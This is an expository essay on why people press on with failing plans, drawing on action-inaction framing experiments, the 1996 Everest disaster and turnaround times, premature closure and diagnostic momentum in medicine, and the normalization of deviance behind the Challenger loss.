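Answers to many of these scenarios could also depend on whether continuing counts as doing something. In a Dutch experiment from 2002, Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people to compare two football coaches whose teams had just lost, one of whom had changed his players beforehand. They found that 78 per cent thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. Only 31 per cent thought so when both teams had also lost their previous match, which suggests that people expect a coach to act after a bad result.

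Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, applied action-inaction framing to failing projects. They gave people a version of Arkes and Blumer's radar-proof plane, with half the budget spent and a better rival product already on sale. For some participants the project would close unless they authorised more money, while for others the money was already approved and the project would continue unless they stopped it.

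In the first experiment, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing was the action and 40 when stopping was the action. The gap was about 9 to 11 points in three later experiments, though in one of them it could have been due to chance. Across all four experiments the effect size was 0.37, larger than the effect of paying for the football ticket in the large replication described earlier.

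Feldman and Wong suggest that this could partly explain the classic results, because Staw and others described escalation as investing more money, which sounds like action. Their data support this only weakly. In the third experiment, one group read a version that, like Arkes and Blumer's original, did not specify which choice was the action. That group averaged 42, closer to the 39 of those who had to act to stop the project than to the 50 of those who had to act to continue it.

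A company would be taking a risk if it responded to these experiments by approving whole budgets in advance and requiring managers to act to cancel a project. Everyone in the experiments had to consider the decision, but in an office a project that continues by default may go unreviewed. A yearly request for money at least makes someone consider whether to continue.

The effect probably does little to explain why pilots press on. On a bad approach, continuing is the default and going around requires action, so a crew that wanted to act after bad news would be more likely to go around. Crews often don't, perhaps because nothing has yet gone wrong clearly enough to feel like a defeat.

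## Summit fever and turnaround times

Summit fever is the climbers' version of get-there-itis. They want to reach the top so badly that they keep going when they should go down. The usual defence is to choose a turnaround time before the summit attempt, a clock time at which climbers must start down wherever they are. The best-known case of climbers ignoring one happened on Mount Everest on 10 May 1996.

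### Why the limit is a clock time

Air pressure at the top of Everest is about a third of that at sea level. Above about 8,000 metres even acclimatised climbers get weaker by the hour, so most use bottled oxygen. On Krakauer's own expedition, described in *Into Thin Air* (1996), each climber carried two bottles and had a third waiting near the top for the way down. Each bottle lasted five or six hours, so a climber who left the highest camp around midnight would run out by 16:00 or 17:00.

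The summit is only the halfway point of the climb. Krakauer left it at about 13:17 and was still 60 metres above camp at 17:30, after waiting most of an hour for people coming up a narrow section. At that pace, someone who left the summit at 15:30 would still be climbing down at 19:40, in the dark and without bottled oxygen. A late climber also has less time to get down if the clouds that rise from the valley most afternoons turn into a storm. Szymczak, Marosz and colleagues (2021), in *Death Zone Weather Extremes Mountaineers Have Experienced in Successful Ascents*, warn that the risk of hypothermia becomes critical when a tired climber stops on the way down or has to spend the night out.

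How a climber feels is an unreliable sign of their condition, because lack of oxygen also impairs judgment. On the way down, Krakauer asked a guide, Andy Harris, to turn off Krakauer's oxygen to save it, but Harris opened the valve fully by mistake. Krakauer felt surprisingly good for ten minutes, then nearly passed out when the bottle was empty. Neal Beidleman, another guide that day, returned to Everest in 2011 and climbed for hours before discovering that his mask had failed, according to the University of Colorado's *When Everest Speaks* (2011).

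The familiar symptoms of altitude sickness don't help much either. *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* (Firth, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) examined accounts of 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres. The accounts mention exhaustion in 34 cases and confusion or coma in 21, but nausea or vomiting in only three and headache in none. A watch is a more reliable guide, and it also shows how slowly the climber has been moving.

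### 10 May 1996

Two commercial expeditions attempted the summit that day from the Nepalese side. Rob Hall, a New Zealander, led one with eight clients, including Krakauer, who was there as a journalist. Scott Fischer, an American, led the other with six. Makalu Gau, the leader of a Taiwanese team, went up with them.

According to Krakauer, Hall repeatedly told his clients that the turnaround time would "probably be 1 P.M." and that they must obey it however close they were to the summit. Two other clients remembered the same time. Other accounts give 2 P.M., which National Geographic describes as the standard turnaround time on Everest. Fischer does not seem to have set a firm time, though Beidleman, who worked for him, later said they had been "inside of our turnaround time" that morning.

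A few days earlier, the Swedish climber Göran Kropp had turned round at 14:00, within an hour of the top. Hall said this showed "incredibly good judgment".

The schedule soon slipped. Two lead Sherpas were supposed to leave 90 minutes early to fix ropes on the steep sections, but they didn't. Climbers waited nearly an hour at about 8,500 metres, and more than an hour at the South Summit, about 100 metres below the top. One of Hall's clients, Frank Fischbeck, had already turned back. At about 11:30 Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Lou Kasischke realised they were unlikely to reach the summit by 13:00, and went down too. Beck Weathers had stopped lower down because he could barely see.

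| Reached the summit | Who | Died on the descent |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after 13:00 | Krakauer, Harris, and Fischer's guide Anatoli Boukreev | Harris |
| 13:25 | Beidleman | |
| 14:10 | Hall, with his client Yasuko Namba and guide Michael Groom at about the same time | Hall, Namba |
| By 15:10 | The last of Fischer's six clients | |
| About 15:30 | Fischer | Fischer |
| After 15:00 | Hall's client Doug Hansen | Hansen |

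Nobody reached the summit by 13:00, so everyone would have had to turn back under a strict 13:00 limit. Hall arrived after 14:00, so he was late by either version of his rule.

Survivors disagree about the end of Hansen's climb to the summit. Krakauer wrote that Hall waited on the summit for more than an hour until Hansen arrived. In Breashears's documentary *Storm Over Everest*, one of Hall's Sherpas says that Hansen had not arrived after an hour, so they went down to meet him. Another, Ang Dorje, says he told Hansen that it was late and they were going down, but Hansen shook his head and pointed at the summit. Hall sent the Sherpas ahead and stayed with Hansen.

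Soon after starting down, Hansen apparently ran out of oxygen and collapsed. Hall radioed for more at 16:31. Two full bottles were at the South Summit, but Harris, badly confused by then, told him they were empty. Hall refused to leave Hansen, and both men died. The storm caught the others lower down. It killed eight people that night, including three members of an Indian expedition on the north side (Schaffer, 2026, *I wish I'd never gone*).

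### Explanations of the day

Michael Roberto, then a Harvard professor, blamed sunk costs and a "dangerous escalation of commitment" near the summit, according to BloombergQuint's *Mount Everest and the High Altitude School of Bad Decisions*. Some of the climbers' accounts support this. Charlotte Fox, one of Fischer's clients, said that once they could see the summit, "you're just pulled in". Hansen had turned back with Hall about 100 metres below the top in 1995, and had worked two jobs to pay for another try. Gau said he felt he had to reach the summit on behalf of a teammate who had died the day before. His reason is close to Thomas Kelly's point that people may want past sacrifices not to have been in vain.

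But the clients who turned back had also spent as much as $70,000 each, and Fischbeck was on his fourth attempt, so sunk costs don't explain why they stopped and the others didn't. The goal proximity effect explains a little more, since these clients were further back in the queue, but it doesn't explain why Kropp turned back near the summit.

The silence was probably due partly to the authority gradient, a difference in status that makes it hard to challenge a leader. Hall's clients were used to leaving decisions to him, and Weathers refused to go down with Taske's group because he had promised Hall he would wait. At about 15:30 Beidleman met Fischer, who was still climbing and looked unwell, but said nothing because "he was Scott". But Taske still told Hall that he was going down, and Hall replied, "It's your call, pal." Hall's clients were free to turn back, but nobody in the group would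 make Hall or Fischer do so.

Krakauer suggests that rivalry between Hall and Fischer played a part. Hall got nobody to the top in 1995, and Fischer was trying to establish himself in the Everest business. Five of Hall's clients were no longer climbing but all of Fischer's were, so each leader may have been waiting for the other to turn round first. A lot of publicity was also at stake. The American Alpine Club's *After Thin Air, The Legacy of the 1996 Mount Everest Tragedy* counts three people broadcasting the ascent on the internet.

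The rivalry explanation is speculative, since both men died and nobody knows what they were thinking. They were also friends who had agreed to share the day and the work on the ropes. Two weeks later Bruce Herrod, a photographer with a South African team, had no rival expedition to beat and passed Fischer's body on the way up, but he still continued to the summit. He reached it alone at 17:00 and died on the way down.

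McMullen and Kier (2016), in *Trapped by the entrepreneurial mindset*, argue that looking for opportunities usually frees people from poor goals but can also trap them in a failing one. Promotion focus, an orientation towards possible gains more than possible losses, drives this behaviour. In their model, the trap depends on how stable the conditions are, how long the project lasts and how specific the goal is. An Everest summit is a specific goal, but the theory fits the improvising Fischer better than Hall. Batista (2022), in *Why Some Entrepreneurs Don't Know When to Quit*, notes that Hall's lapse puzzled his colleagues because he was so conservative and methodical.

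*Deliverance, Denial, and the Death Zone* (Elmes and Barry, 1999) offers an explanation based on narcissism and regression in the expeditions, which it connects to changes in high-altitude climbing. Such broad explanations do not easily account for the four clients from the same expedition who chose to turn back.

Bad luck with the weather played a part. Krakauer thinks that probably nobody would have died if the storm had come two hours later, and that it could have killed 18 or 20 people if it had come an hour earlier. Hall had also had good weather on every previous summit day, which may have made him overconfident. But the storm was fairly typical for Everest, and it doesn't explain why so many people were still near the top at 15:00. The storm also wasn't Hansen's only problem, since he had collapsed in much the same way on the descent in 1995.

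### When people die on Everest

Firth and colleagues covered 1921 to 2006. Dodge, Zheng and colleagues, in *Updates to Mortality on Mount Everest*, extended the count to 2024.

| | 1921–2006 | 2007–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who climbed above base camp | 14,138 | 16,247 |
| Deaths above base camp | 192 (1.4%) | 117 (0.7%) |
| Deaths after climbing above 8,000 metres | 94 | 60 |
| Of those, deaths on the way down from the summit | 53 (56%) | 40 (67%) |
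| Death rate of climbers, excluding Sherpas, descending from the summit by the standard routes in spring | 3.0% (42 of 1,395, from 1982) | 0.8% (35 of 4,506) |

In the earlier period, the median summit time on the standard routes was between 09:00 and 10:00 for climbers who survived the descent and between 13:00 and 14:00 for those who died. About three quarters of the survivors had reached the summit by noon, compared with only about a quarter of those who died.

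Of every 1,000 people who reached the summit by these routes, about 19 died on the descent. Roughly 14 of those 19 had arrived after noon, as had about 245 of the 981 survivors. The death rate was therefore roughly 5 per cent for those who arrived after noon and under 1 per cent for those who arrived before.

The summit time itself doesn't explain all of that difference. Firth and colleagues regard reaching the summit late as partly an early sign of the exhaustion that later kills people. If so, sending a slow climber down would save fewer lives than the figures suggest, because the climber may already be ill. Sixteen of the 94 died after turning back short of the summit. The figures also combine several decades, and earlier climbers may have been slower and worse equipped.

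Even a perfectly enforced turnaround time would fail to prevent many deaths, since at least half of those who died had reached the summit before 14:00. A noon limit would have turned back about three quarters of those who died, but for each of them it would also have turned back about 17 people who got down safely.

Storms like the one in 1996 are not the usual cause of death. Firth and colleagues judged that worsening weather contributed to 14 of 56 deaths in the Mays from 1975 to 2006. Dodge and colleagues found that worsening weather may have directly caused one of the 117 deaths since 2007. They suggest that better forecasts, fixed ropes all the way up, better oxygen equipment and more help for stragglers may have helped reduce deaths. They did not analyse summit times, so it is unclear whether climbers now keep to their turnaround times more strictly.

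Queues on Everest have become much longer since 1996. On 23 May 2019, 396 people tried for the summit. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) compared the two busiest days of that season with the other 11. The death rate was 1.0 per cent on the busy days and 1.2 per cent on the others, and over 90 per cent of climbers reached the top in both groups. In 2018 nobody who tried for the summit died, so deaths did not differ between busy and quieter days.

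This is weak evidence that queues are harmless. Climbers crowd onto the days with the best weather, which could hide any harm, and with so few deaths the comparison could easily miss a doubling of the risk. The high success rate shows that few people turned back after leaving the top camp. Nepal's debates about new rules have concerned climbers' age and experience, and Huey and colleagues found no link between experience in Nepal and the risk of dying.

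### Why Hall's limit failed

Hall was firm about the principle of a limit but vague about the hour, and Fischer seems to have been vaguer still, so the common explanation that the limit was negotiable is partly true. However, there is no record of anyone persuading Hall to extend it. He just didn't apply it. He was capable of enforcing a limit that day, since he gave Weathers 30 minutes for his sight to improve and told him to stay where he was if it didn't. Turning back someone close to the top is harder. Guy Cotter, a guide who had worked with Hall, said that a client set on a nearby summit will "laugh in your face and keep going up".

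Hall also wanted the summit himself, or at least for his clients. On his way up, he told Krakauer he wished more of them had made it. He had talked Hansen into coming back and given him a discount, so turning him back a second time would have been especially hard. But Hall had much the same motives in 1995, when he did turn Hansen back. Wanting the summit made the limit harder to enforce, but it can't fully explain why he failed to enforce it.

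The third explanation, that nothing happened when the turnaround time passed, has the best support. At 13:00 about 20 people were still on their way up, and no one had the job of telling them to stop. When Hall radioed from the summit at 14:30, he told base camp that Hansen was in sight and they would come down as soon as Hansen arrived. The base camp manager recalls asking about the weather, but does not mention bringing up the time. Ang Dorje did bring it up with Hansen, but he worked for Hall and couldn't overrule him.

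The limit did work for Hutchison, Taske and Kasischke. At 11:30, while they still had enough oxygen and daylight to get down comfortably, they compared their progress with the limit and didn't wait for anyone to enforce it.

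## Premature closure and diagnostic momentum

A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis usually has no check as simple as the watch climbers use to judge their progress, and may treat the wrong illness for days.

Premature closure means accepting a plausible diagnosis before checking it enough, and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) separates it from confirmation bias, which affects how people look for and interpret later information. Neither bias requires the doctor to stop early, since a doctor could spend a week ordering tests that are all for the same disease.

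Diagnostic momentum is clinicians' tendency to treat a diagnosis as more certain as it passes from one to the next. Unlike premature closure, which one clinician can commit alone, it involves at least two, and each may be acting sensibly by trusting a colleague.

### How a guess becomes a fact

The Hospitalist's *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* describes a handover of this kind. The hospital was admitting the woman for further diagnostic evaluation. The emergency department resident ordered furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, and told the night resident, without expressing any doubt, that she was an "elderly woman with hypertension, diabetes, and heart failure" whose heart failure had got worse. Mull and his co-authors, who analysed it for a medical journal, say that the case ended badly.

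Suppose the emergency doctor in a case like this thinks heart failure is 80 per cent likely, and the main alternative is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The doctor writes only "heart failure", which leaves the 20 per cent chance of another cause out of the record. The night doctor copies the diagnosis into the admission note. Oxygen makes the patient more comfortable, as it might with a clot, and the night doctor adds that the patient is responding to treatment. A third doctor repeats the diagnosis when requesting a heart scan, so three doctors appear to agree when the next team reads the notes.

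That agreement would be strong evidence if each doctor had examined her independently. Suppose half of patients like her have heart failure, and a doctor working alone diagnoses it in 80 per cent of those who have it and 20 per cent of those who don't. One diagnosis then makes heart failure 80 per cent likely, and three independent diagnoses make it about 98 per cent likely. If the second and third doctors copied the first, heart failure is still only 80 per cent likely. Counting copies as separate evidence is the opposite of the mistake the Little Rock crew may have made with the wind reports.

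Emergency doctors have to use provisional labels because they must start treatment before all the results are in. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026), a review of handovers, attributes the problem to not telling the next team that the label is provisional. Its examples, such as a "gastritis" that is really a heart attack, are Kshatri's own illustrations. The experiments described below each test at most one handover, so there is little direct evidence of how quickly doctors come to treat a label as settled over several.

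### How often premature closure leads to error

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases, system problems such as poor communication to 65, and both to 46. In the remaining seven cases, nobody was at fault. Premature closure was the most common cause, while faulty knowledge was uncommon.

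Like the NTSB's accident counts, these figures come only from cases that went wrong. Doctors also settle early on diagnoses that turn out to be right, but Graber and his colleagues did not collect those cases for comparison. The researchers also knew the correct diagnosis when they looked for causes, which makes it easier to spot a moment when the doctor should have kept looking. Martínez and Martínez point out that even experts in diagnostic error often disagree about which biases a case contains.

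Diagnostic errors are common enough to matter, whatever their cause. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a 2026 study, found them in 15 per cent of patients on medical wards, and 83 per cent of those patients suffered harm. A similar American study found a rate of 7 per cent, possibly because it defined an error more narrowly.

### Giving doctors a wrong diagnosis

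Researchers can avoid judging errors in hindsight by introducing the error themselves. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had 156 Swiss medical students examine a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. The patient said his family doctor had sent him in urgently. Some students heard only that it was an emergency, some that the doctor had diagnosed a heart attack, and some that the doctor had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism. The only other difference was that students given the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 44 qualified doctors, without the group that heard the correct diagnosis.

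Three other experiments used written cases:

- Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, put a distracting detail into some cases. A man with liver disease, for example, had once had prostate cancer, which led some students to diagnose a recurrence.
- Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, gave residents a colleague's suggested diagnosis and tracked their eyes as they read.
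- Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic*, reasoning, put the suggestion in a referral letter to medical interns.

| Experiment | Participants | Average accuracy without the misleading cue | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 104 students (in these two groups) | 92% | 27% |
| Meyer and colleagues | 44 doctors | 95% | 65% |
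| Al Essa and colleagues, detail at the start | 58 students | 27% | 11% |
| Staal and colleagues (2024) | 19 residents | 57% (with a correct suggestion) | 20% |
| Staal and colleagues (2022) | 39 interns | 46% | 51% |

In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, the doctors acted on their diagnoses. Those with the wrong diagnosis were more likely to order a blood test for clots (52 per cent against 17) and less likely to give nitroglycerin, a heart drug (21 per cent against 76). The researchers stopped the doctors' part of the trial early because the difference was already clear, and stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect.

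Eye-tracking showed that residents who accepted the wrong suggestion looked at the evidence for the right diagnosis for 3.9 seconds on average, almost exactly as long as those who had the right suggestion and agreed with it. So they saw the evidence, but it didn't change their minds. Residents who rejected the wrong suggestion and found the right diagnosis spent 6.3 seconds on the same evidence, perhaps because they looked harder, or because they had recognised the disease and were checking. Confidence averaged 67 per cent both for residents who were wrong after a wrong suggestion and for those who were right after a correct one, so it didn't indicate who was right.

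Al Essa and colleagues measured reading time to test for premature closure. If the distracting detail made students weigh two diagnoses, they should have read more slowly. With the detail at the start, they read about 11 per cent faster, which suggests that they paid less attention to the rest. But the researchers had told the students to hurry and had said that the first impression is often correct, so the instructions may account for some of this. Accuracy also fell when the detail came at the end, with no significant change in reading time, so premature closure can't explain every such error.

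The 2022 experiment is the exception. The interns considered fewer alternatives when given any suggestion, right or wrong, but the suggestion did not significantly affect their accuracy. Staal and colleagues suggest that beginners reason more analytically, but this fits poorly with the results of the Swiss students, who did much worse than the doctors. Chance seems a more likely explanation, since in the case of a painful leg, 11 of 15 interns were right with the wrong suggestion and only 4 of 13 with none.

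Researchers also disagree about whether more knowledge would help. Al Essa and colleagues argue that people are more susceptible to the bias when they lack knowledge, and cite their earlier studies in which doctors who knew how to tell similar diseases apart resisted it. But the Swiss students who knew the typical symptoms of a heart attack were no more likely than the others to ask the patient about them. These results are compatible because knowing the symptoms of one disease is different from knowing what distinguishes it from another.

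### Triage notes in real hospitals

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by people with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1 per cent of visits, the triage nurse's note mentioned heart failure. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that doctors tested 8.8 per cent of this group for a pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4 per cent of the others, and tested this group 15.5 minutes later on average.

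Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure were about as likely as the others to have a diagnosed embolism within 30 days, at roughly 1 per cent. But emergency doctors found it during the visit in only 0.05 per cent of them, against 0.24 per cent of the others. That is about two patients, where the others' rate would have given about 11.

Nurses don't mention heart failure in these notes at random. The patients whose notes mentioned it had been in hospital with heart failure more often and had fewer recorded risk factors for a clot, and they may also have described their symptoms to the doctor differently. The similar 30-day rates suggest that the notes didn't identify lower-risk patients. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delay harmed anyone.

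### Compared with a cockpit

A doctor who treats a patient for heart failure usually believes the patient has it, whereas the Burbank captain knew his approach was outside the limits. The doctor's treatment follows from a belief that persists, so the problem is mostly in what Orasanu and Martin would call situation assessment.

The experiments isolate one part of plan continuation, the tendency to interpret new evidence in light of a first impression. Dismukes and his colleagues call this expectation bias when it happens in the cockpit. The participants had not chosen the diagnosis, so they had no earlier decision to justify. They had also invested no effort in it and were not nearing a goal, as pilots are when they approach their destination. A wrong first impression was enough to mislead them without these pressures, although some of its influence may have been reasonable trust in another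 doctor. That trust was absent in Al Essa and colleagues' study, where the misleading detail came from the patient's own history.

This also limits what we can learn from medicine about pilots who knowingly press on. A consultant who has treated someone for a month may have a reputation to protect, but these experiments did not test that.

Feedback is slower in medicine than in aviation. The Little Rock crew learned within minutes that they should not have landed, while an emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient after the handover. Doctors therefore have fewer chances to learn from a wrong diagnosis, and the next team may take the silence as a sign that nothing went wrong.

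Doctors also usually lack an easy, safe default like a go-around. A doctor who abandons a diagnosis still has a sick patient and may have no better diagnosis to act on. More tests take time and can do harm, since a chest scan for clots exposes the patient to radiation. At the rate in the veterans' hospitals, doctors would have to test about 90 patients to find one embolism, so stopping the search early is often correct. But unlike a flight crew, which must choose between landing and going around, doctors can treat the most likely illness while testing for another.

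### Getting doctors to think again

Many remedies ask doctors to reconsider their first diagnosis. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues gave 167 doctors in Switzerland eight difficult written cases. The doctors wrote down a quick diagnosis and then returned to the case, either without instructions or with instructions to list the evidence for their diagnosis, the evidence against it, or both. Average accuracy rose only from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1. The type of instruction made no significant difference, so looking for contrary evidence, the usual advice against confirmation bias, did no better than looking for support.

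*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 experiments on tools for improving doctors' reasoning. When three studies that had trained people beforehand were left out, the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the 0.27 for the football ticket scenario in the sunk-cost replication.

Some trials found no benefit. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW, which prompts doctors to ask how sure they are, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. People solved an average of 2.8 of ten cases with the checklist and 3.1 without it. On a case designed to trigger diagnostic momentum, four of 37 people were right with the checklist and three of 37 without it. About three quarters of the recruits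 dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Doctors interviewed separately liked the checklist, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to whether such tools work.

The University of Iowa's *Diagnostic Time-Out* trial tested a checklist on real patients. Seven doctors read aloud a list of possible diagnoses for each patient's main symptom, which took 80 seconds on average, while seven others worked as usual. The doctors with the list considered 6.5 diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.4 for the others, but their error rate of 11.2 per cent was not significantly lower than the others' 17.8 per cent. With only 100 patients, the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The list led a doctor to correct a wrong diagnosis in only one case, and no doctor abandoned a right diagnosis because of it.

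Reflection may work better when it targets the suggested diagnosis itself. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic teaching, describes a study of 79 residents in which reflection reduced their acceptance of misleading referral diagnoses from 25.9 to 17.6 per cent. Timing could matter too. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial with 297 family doctors, early suggestions raised accuracy from 63 to 69 per cent, while late ones made no reliable difference. This would fit with doctors having already settled on an answer, though the late group's accuracy, at 65 per cent, was not far behind.

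Another approach is to change what the next doctor reads. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis, but this would remove useful information when the diagnosis is right. Kshatri's advice to pass on the most likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the degree of doubt therefore seems better. No trial cited here tests either proposal.

A routine test gets done even when nobody doubts the diagnosis. In the Swiss experiment, eight doctors given the wrong label misdiagnosed the patient, but six of them had ordered a full electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would probably have revealed the heart attack. Only 14 of the 38 students who misdiagnosed the patient had ordered one. A rule that every patient with chest pain gets a full electrocardiogram would have required the other 24 to order it too.

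## Normalization of deviance

A rule that every patient with chest pain gets a full electrocardiogram helps only while doctors follow it. Groups often relax a standard gradually because nothing bad happened after earlier departures from it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

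### The O-rings

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between cases against the burning gas inside. The designers expected hot gas never to touch the rings, so even slight burning of the rubber was an anomaly.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the problem with the booster joints back to a 1977 test, in which the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted a new design, but the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not think the movement mattered, and the basic design stayed. NASA recovered the boosters after launch, so engineers could see what had happened to the O-rings that sealed the joints.

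| Flight | What engineers found | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Did not report it at the review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far (53°F) | Hot gas got past primary rings and heated a backup ring | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
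| April 1985 | A primary ring 0.171 inches deep in erosion that had never sealed, and an eroded backup | Blamed the leak test, changed it and kept flying |

The 1984 calculation moved the boundary of acceptable damage furthest. It left a margin of only about 5 per cent, but it turned damage that the design had ruled out into damage that engineers had predicted, so they could treat later erosion as normal if it stayed within the limit. When erosion on the April 1985 flight went far past the limit, they looked for a special cause and decided that putty in the joint had hidden a faulty ring during the leak test. They raised the test pressure so that the air would always blow through the putty.

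Both organisations knew that raising the air pressure again could worsen the erosion, because the air left holes through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. After an earlier increase, the share of flights with damaged rings at the rocket nozzle had risen from 12 to 56 per cent. After the new increase, it was 88 per cent.

### Why Vaughan rejects the usual story

Vaughan disagreed with the many people who concluded that NASA managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. After examining the record of decisions from 1977 onwards, she argued in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the actions the Commission treated as rule violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, after the April 1985 flight, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived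 it for six flights in a row. Although the term sounds like a ban on flying, Mulloy testified that it meant he had to address the problem at the formal review before each launch.

Vaughan gives three reasons why people inside NASA came to see the damage as normal. The first is how the evidence reached the engineers. The shuttle was a new, reusable vehicle, so they expected to find and repair some damage after every flight. Most flights came back with undamaged boosters, and each time a ring was damaged the engineers found a local cause and fixed it, so they never saw one strong signal that the design was bad.

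The second is NASA's requirement that staff back their judgments with numbers, keep down costs and delays, and follow procedure. Stopping flights for lengthy tests was expensive, and following every rule reassured people that their conclusions were sound.

The third is that reviewers outside the group depended on it for information, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior managers could challenge only what the engineers showed them. After the cold launch in January 1985, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top level of review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

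On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three states held a telephone conference because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' charts and harshly challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers and came back recommending a launch. According to Vaughan, all but one of the engineers expected more damage to the O-rings but not a disaster.

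The participants had compared only the flights with damaged rings, whose joint temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found that rings had shown heat damage on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The joint was at 31°F when *Challenger* launched.

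### Objections to her account

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared shuttle flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) replied that someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff thought each flight was safe.

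That reply answers a charge of recklessness, but Feynman objected to the officials' reasoning, writing in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that they had "fooled themselves". They had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Vaughan could accept this criticism, since she is explaining why the reasoning seemed sound to the people using it.

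A more serious objection is that some insiders saw the danger clearly. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could cause "loss of human life". Another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a memo in October with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. The standard had evidently not moved for everyone. The Columbia Board concedes that not all engineers agreed in those last months, but says that the managers' view prevailed. Vaughan's theory therefore explains why the organisation kept approving flights better than it explains what each person in it believed.

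Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is also hard to accept in full. NASA required launch constraints to go to a higher level of management, and the Commission found that this one did not. The Commission called this a communication failure, so it may have been an oversight. But following the rules wouldn't prove good faith, because a manager can follow every procedure and still give the schedule too much weight. Vaughan agrees that production pressure was important, but argues that it shaped what people saw as reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. This is hard to settle from documents, since someone who deliberately favoured the schedule would probably not have written that down.

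Others worry that blaming a culture excuses the people in it. The Columbia Board held that individuals remain responsible, but that replacing them will not fix the problem if their successors face the same pressures.

The loss of *Columbia* in 2003 is often cited as confirmation of the theory. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch. The design did not allow for foam to come loose, but it had done so repeatedly, and NASA had come to treat the damage as routine maintenance. The Board compared NASA's engineering experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each worse case. However, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing that comparison, so the chapter is not independent support for her theory.

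Feynman's findings on the shuttle's main engines are better evidence, because he reported them ten years before her book. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure and required test engines to run for twice the certified time. NASA seems to have started with the same rule. After blades cracked, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds of running, where it had already found a crack, and by the end it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure.

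### How it differs from plan continuation

| | Normalization of deviance | Plan continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A group | Usually one operator or crew |
| How long it takes | Months or years | Minutes or hours |
| The standard | Has moved, so people believe they are meeting it | Still stands, but the operator does not act on it |
| What a fresh crew would notice | Probably nothing unusual | Probably that the plan is failing |

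A slow drift leaves more time to intervene, as Vaughan points out in later work on both shuttles, but the people involved have less reason to do so. A colleague who has just come on duty might rescue a tired crew, whereas a new NASA engineer would learn from the group that burnt rings were acceptable. Vaughan therefore suggests frequent visits by regulators, who can see what insiders take for granted. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference. But outsiders also need the authority to stop the work. In 1985 a safety panel told NASA not to treat the shuttle as a routine vehicle, but NASA continued to do so.

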